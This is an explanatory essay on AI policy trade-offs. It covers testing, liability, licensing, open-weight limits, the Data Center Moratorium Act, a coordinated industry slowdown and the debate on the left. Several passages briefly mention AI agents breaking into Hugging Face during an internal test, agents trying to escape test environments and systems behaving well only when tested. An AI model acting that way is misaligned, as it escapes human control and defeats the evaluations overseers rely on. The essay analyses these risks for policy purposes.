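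Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, went further in September, saying he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Anyone who lowers an estimate because the signs are missing has to raise it when some of them appear. If the events of 2026 were twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, someone who had lowered their estimate to 8.2% should now raise it to about 15%. A sceptic could reply that badly secured software often gets into places it shouldn't, so the break-in was nearly as likely in a safe world. If so, the estimate should hardly change. To judge which view is right, researchers would need to know why the agents behaved as they did and whether more capable agents behave that way more often.

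## Choosing policies when both kinds of problem exist

A legislator who doesn't know whether the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1% or 10% still has to vote on AI bills. Some bills would be worth passing at either figure, so those votes are easy. For instance, a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would help both people who fear runaway agents and those who fear chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves. Other bills would reduce one danger but increase another.

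### Seven measures compared

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes, even if the company was careful. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. A data centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building the large computing sites used to train and run AI. Present harms include discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, lost jobs and higher electricity bills. The ratings below are judgements that assume a reasonably honest and competent government.

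| Measure | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Present harms | Cost to freedoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing with incident reports | Some help | Some help: outsiders learn what companies have built | Strong help | Low |
| Strict liability | Little help with extinction, more with smaller accidents | Mixed: firms pay for harm, but big ones can afford it more easily | Strong help | Low |
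| Licensing of the largest models | Some help now, strong help if officials learn to tell which systems are safe | Harmful unless competition rules go with it | Little help | Moderate: officials decide who may build |
| Data centre moratorium | Some help, less if building moves abroad | Mixed: slows the giants, but protects owners of existing sites from new rivals | Helps with bills and pollution, not with discrimination | Moderate |
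| Limits on open-weight models | Some help | Harmful | Mixed: fewer deepfake tools, but less outside research | High: restricts what people may publish and study |
| Permission for rivals to coordinate on safety | Possibly strong help | Harmful without supervision | Little help | Low to moderate: companies settle questions that voters should |
| Taxes or public ownership | Little help | Strong help if no small group controls the proceeds | Helps people who lose income | Low for taxes, higher for forced sales |

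Independent testing is the safest choice for someone who is unsure. The same inspectors could check whether a hiring program marks down women and whether an agent tries to get out of its test environment. Testing would also provide evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, which a tax or a construction ban can't do. But a good result would justify less confidence if systems got better at behaving well only during tests.

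Strict liability helps the victims of everyday harm most. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program can rarely find out what the developer did wrong, and under strict liability they wouldn't have to.

The sharpest conflict is between keeping AI under control and keeping power widely spread. Licensing, limits on open-weight models and coordination between rivals can all make dangerous systems easier to control, but usually by leaving decisions to fewer people. Suppose twelve companies could train the largest models and a licensing law cut that number to three. Inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch, and fewer teams would be racing each other. But three companies could charge higher prices than twelve could, and a president who wanted AI companies to spy on opponents would have to threaten to revoke only three licences.

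Good design could prevent some of this. An independent agency could issue licences based on published technical criteria, with a right of appeal to a court. Competition authorities could stop licence holders from buying one another. The law could also expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it, which would limit the law's damage if the danger turned out to be small.

Limits on open-weight models are harder to improve in this way. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, which is a good reason for caution. But small companies, academics and poorer countries rely on these models, and outsiders study them to find bias and security flaws. The limits would also not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was mostly the work of a model that OpenAI used only internally. A narrower rule would make developers test the few most capable models before publishing them,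 and hold back any that could help someone make a pathogen.

Taxing AI companies or taking them into public ownership could spread wealth, but it could also make a misaligned system harder to stop. If taxes on AI companies paid for a fifth of public spending, a government that shut down a system it suspected was misaligned might soon have to cut pensions. Putting the revenue in a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's, and spending only the returns, would reduce the pressure to keep the system running.

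### The Data Center Moratorium Act

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill that tries to deal with both kinds of problem at once. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States, though existing ones could keep running. The ban would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

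- The government reviews AI products before release, so that they don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, have local consent and create union jobs.

The bill would also ban exports of AI data centre chips to countries without comparable laws. Its stated reasons include both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes us out and the electricity demand of a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

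Someone worried about extinction would understandably want these allies. The New Republic cites a Gallup survey from May in which 71% of Americans opposed new AI data centres in their communities. Opposition to nuclear power plants never rose above 63% in one of Gallup's long-running surveys. Extinction draws smaller crowds. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a march of about 200 people in San Francisco in March as the largest AI safety protest in American history. Hundreds had turned up to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people, to object to a single data centre.

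Many safety advocates were still uneasy. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He quotes the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks environmental and labour groups will win any trade-off because they have bigger lobbies and more supporters.

This worry is more serious because of how the ban would end. Under the bill, the ban continues until a law meets all the conditions and expressly lifts it, but one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could lift the ban in return for cheaper electricity and union jobs, and leave out the safety review. To prevent that, safety advocates would need the votes of allies who had already got what they wanted.

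The safety aims may already be weakening. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sanders's office, said that AI products must not threaten "the future of humanity". In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced that phrase in the same passage with "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez mentions "existential harm", but her examples are surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), an Axios article, reports that her chief of staff declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology itself.

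Hashim also complains that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective". A more specific gap is that the bill requires review only before a product is released. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, with no release to review. A company could pass every review and still lose control of a system it never released. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

A construction ban is also an indirect way to slow dangerous research, because companies could use their existing computers for a bigger training run and put off other work. Sanders has justified the bill with the 2023 open letter that called on governments to "institute a moratorium", but williamkiely points out on the forum LessWrong that the letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, wherever their computers were.

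Development could also move abroad. Local opposition may already be pushing some projects to other parts of the US. A developer that dropped plans for a data centre in Matthews, North Carolina, later proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. A national ban would stop moves within the country but not a move to Abu Dhabi, which is one reason Bregman thinks moratoriums don't work. The ban on chip exports should make moving abroad harder. But by the spring Chinese companies already had 41% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and Hashim says that without a route to an international treaty, export controls are a stopgap.

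A moratorium could also hurt users. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". If demand kept growing and supply did not, prices would probably rise, and large companies could outbid schools and small firms for the remaining computing power.

Defenders of the bill treat it mainly as a way to build a coalition. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts the political reasoning but rejects the policy. A commenter on Asterisk replied that safety comes first among the bill's aims and seems to matter more to Sanders than labour or the environment. Hashim admits that the alternatives may be even harder to achieve, and that joining the populists may be the only way to be heard.

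That is a reasonable bet, but it is risky if the coalition's other arguments are weak. Local campaigners complain most often about water, although data centres use little of it compared with farms and factories. If the public decides that complaint is exaggerated, it may take the coalition's warnings about extinction less seriously.

The bill now has some chance of passing, though in the spring one forecaster put that chance at "less than zero". Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also wants a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), and urged his party to act before it lost its majority. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could still veto the bill.

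The bill's supporters now talk mostly about things other than extinction. On 17 November, the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference where members of Congress called for its passage. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, the strained grid, and dirty air and water. These are real problems, but a government could solve all of them while companies kept building systems that nobody could control.

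### Slowing down together

In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies urged a slowdown, which Geo News' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) called "a rare show of unity". Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

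Outsiders can have trouble telling a safety pause from a cartel. Suppose two companies each spend $30 billion a year on training new models, mainly to stop customers from leaving for the other. If both skip a year, neither loses customers and each saves $30 billion. Subscribers keep paying the same price but get older models, and this harm is the same whether the companies paused for safety or for profit.

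For this reason, American courts are wary of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In the 1970s, a society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. But companies may jointly ask the government for rules that would restrict them all. They may also make the same choice separately, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement, not just that several executives said similar things in public.

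The companies disagreed about how much the law restricted them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even a failed lawsuit may discourage cautious lawyers from approving such talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The advantage of guidance is that courts could still punish companies that used safety meetings to fix prices.

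A company can avoid the problem by slowing down alone. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's delay probably won't postpone dangerous capabilities by much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled a median postponement of two to three days, less than half a day for each week Anthropic waits. If every leading laboratory waited six weeks and stopped its other research too, the postponement might approach six weeks. The forecast could easily be wrong, but it fits Gan's finding that one careful laboratory lowers the risk much less than a rule for all laboratories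 would.

Anthropic's delay may still be useful in other ways. Six weeks could be long enough for the company to fix a particular security flaw in its systems, and rivals can now delay without being the first to do so. But Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, and the public has no say in whether the improvements are good enough.

If governments let rival companies coordinate, they could make a cartel much less likely by limiting what the companies discuss. They could allow discussion of safety tests, incidents and the conditions for starting a large training run, but not prices, wages or customers. An official could attend the meetings and publish the results, and the permission could expire after two years. Governments could also require companies to spend on safety research whatever they save by pausing. In the example above, the companies would then no longer keep the $30 billion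 that gives them a motive to use danger as an excuse to pause.

A law that slowed every company equally would be even safer for democracy. Elected legislators would decide how long the pause lasted, and small companies outside the talks would have a chance to object. But Congress may take years to pass a law, while executives can reach an agreement in a weekend. Neither an American law nor an American waiver would bind laboratories in China, so a long pause would need an international agreement.

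### The argument on the political left

The left disagrees about whether AI is powerful enough to be worth fearing, so people who distrust large companies may not all support strict rules on it. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing AI as elaborate autocomplete. He quotes four magazines that describe language models as machines for predicting words or rearranging old text, and compares this to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know how it traps heat. He argues that "It only predicts the next word" is similarly misleading, because predicting words well may require a system to represent a great deal about the world.

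The journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that polls show more concern than enthusiasm about AI, that local coalitions have stopped data centres, and that the public cheered the striking actors and screenwriters in 2023. He credits much of this to left-wing criticism of AI's effects on jobs, energy and artists' rights. He also suspects that people who call the left ignorant really want to change the terms of the debate.

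Merchant and Kagan-Kans could easily both be right, because Merchant is writing about public opinion and Kagan-Kans about whether intellectuals understand the technology. Kagan-Kans thinks left-of-centre politicians are more alert than the magazines. A movement can win votes with a poor account of what AI can do, but the account matters when the movement writes laws. Rules for employers and publishers may be enough if AI can only imitate old text, but if agents can break into other companies' computers, someone also has to regulate what happens inside AI laboratories.

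Merchant's view of AI is close to the claim that its risks are familiar political problems. According to the introduction to Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he sees a centuries-old power struggle in which bosses use new machines to weaken workers, while others see a technological revolution. His view may describe many workplaces accurately, but it leaves out the possibility of the bosses losing control of the machines.

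Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 groups in California, mostly sided with the critics. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that the left talks too much about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" and too little about what people feel when a chatbot befriends their child. She adds that it doesn't matter politically whether AI is as powerful as its makers say, since it is already changing society. This is good advice for organisers, but legislators need to know how powerful AI is to choose the right safeguards.

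Bregman worries about engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids, but most of all about the power that a few companies and their owners could gain. He wants governments to hire many more AI experts and negotiate treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He also wants democracies, especially in Europe, to build data centres quickly, which is almost the opposite of what Sanders proposes. These remedies may conflict. European computing power would make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it could also add another competitor to the AI race unless a treaty came first.

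*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, accepts both kinds of concern. It says that AI clearly risks catastrophic harm whether or not it leads to extinction, and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the future. Someone who takes this view can oppose the companies without first deciding whether their warnings are sincere.

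Even people who agree that AI is powerful have to choose a policy on work. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat asks whether the left wants to preserve human jobs or tax the wealth that comes from replacing them. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, he notes that keeping people in their jobs could also be "a hedge against a rogue AI". The moratorium bill's goals include both job protection and shared wealth. These partly conflict, because a company that can't replace its staff will have less AI profit to share. Keeping human staff in power stations and armies might still be worth the lost profit, since they could refuse an illegal order or notice a system misbehaving.

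### Agreeing on policies for different reasons

Scholars proposed ways to bring the two sides together well before ChatGPT. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that it was a mistake to divide the field between those who study present problems and those who study distant ones. Research on making today's systems reliable and understandable could help with more powerful systems later, and the institutions governments build now will affect how they handle future developments.

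In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without agreeing on why. For instance, a hunter, a biologist and a priest might all vote to protect a forest. Stix and Maas thought the two AI communities could similarly cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views.

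Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right that the problems overlap. The break-in at Hugging Face was both an ordinary security failure that harmed another company and a small example of AI systems escaping human control. But the people concerned with each kind of problem have been slow to work together. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Kagan-Kans that critics regularly call him a useful idiot for the big technology companies. Merchant says that Sanders's talk of extinction alienates some people on the labour left. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina in March, Sanders backed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by a prominent safety advocate backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

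There have been successes too. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, best known in this area for fighting over digital copies of performers, endorsed California's bill on catastrophic risk, though the governor vetoed it. Bracy describes a conference in New Orleans, organised by the Future of Life Institute, where religious leaders, bereaved parents, right-wing influencers and progressives wrote a shared declaration on AI in two days. She had never met 97% of them. She left thinking there was a foundation for a movement, though a declaration is much easier to agree on than a law.

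The agreements that Stix and Maas recommend seem to work best when a bill specifies what companies must do. An actor and an extinction researcher can support the same safety test for different reasons, and the test stays the same after the vote. Agreement on the moratorium is less stable because the bill leaves most of the details until Congress writes the law that ends it. By then, a union satisfied with the job protections might see no reason to wait for a better safety review. To find out whether they would hold out for one another's demands, the groups behind the bill could draft that law together now and say which parts they would refuse to drop.
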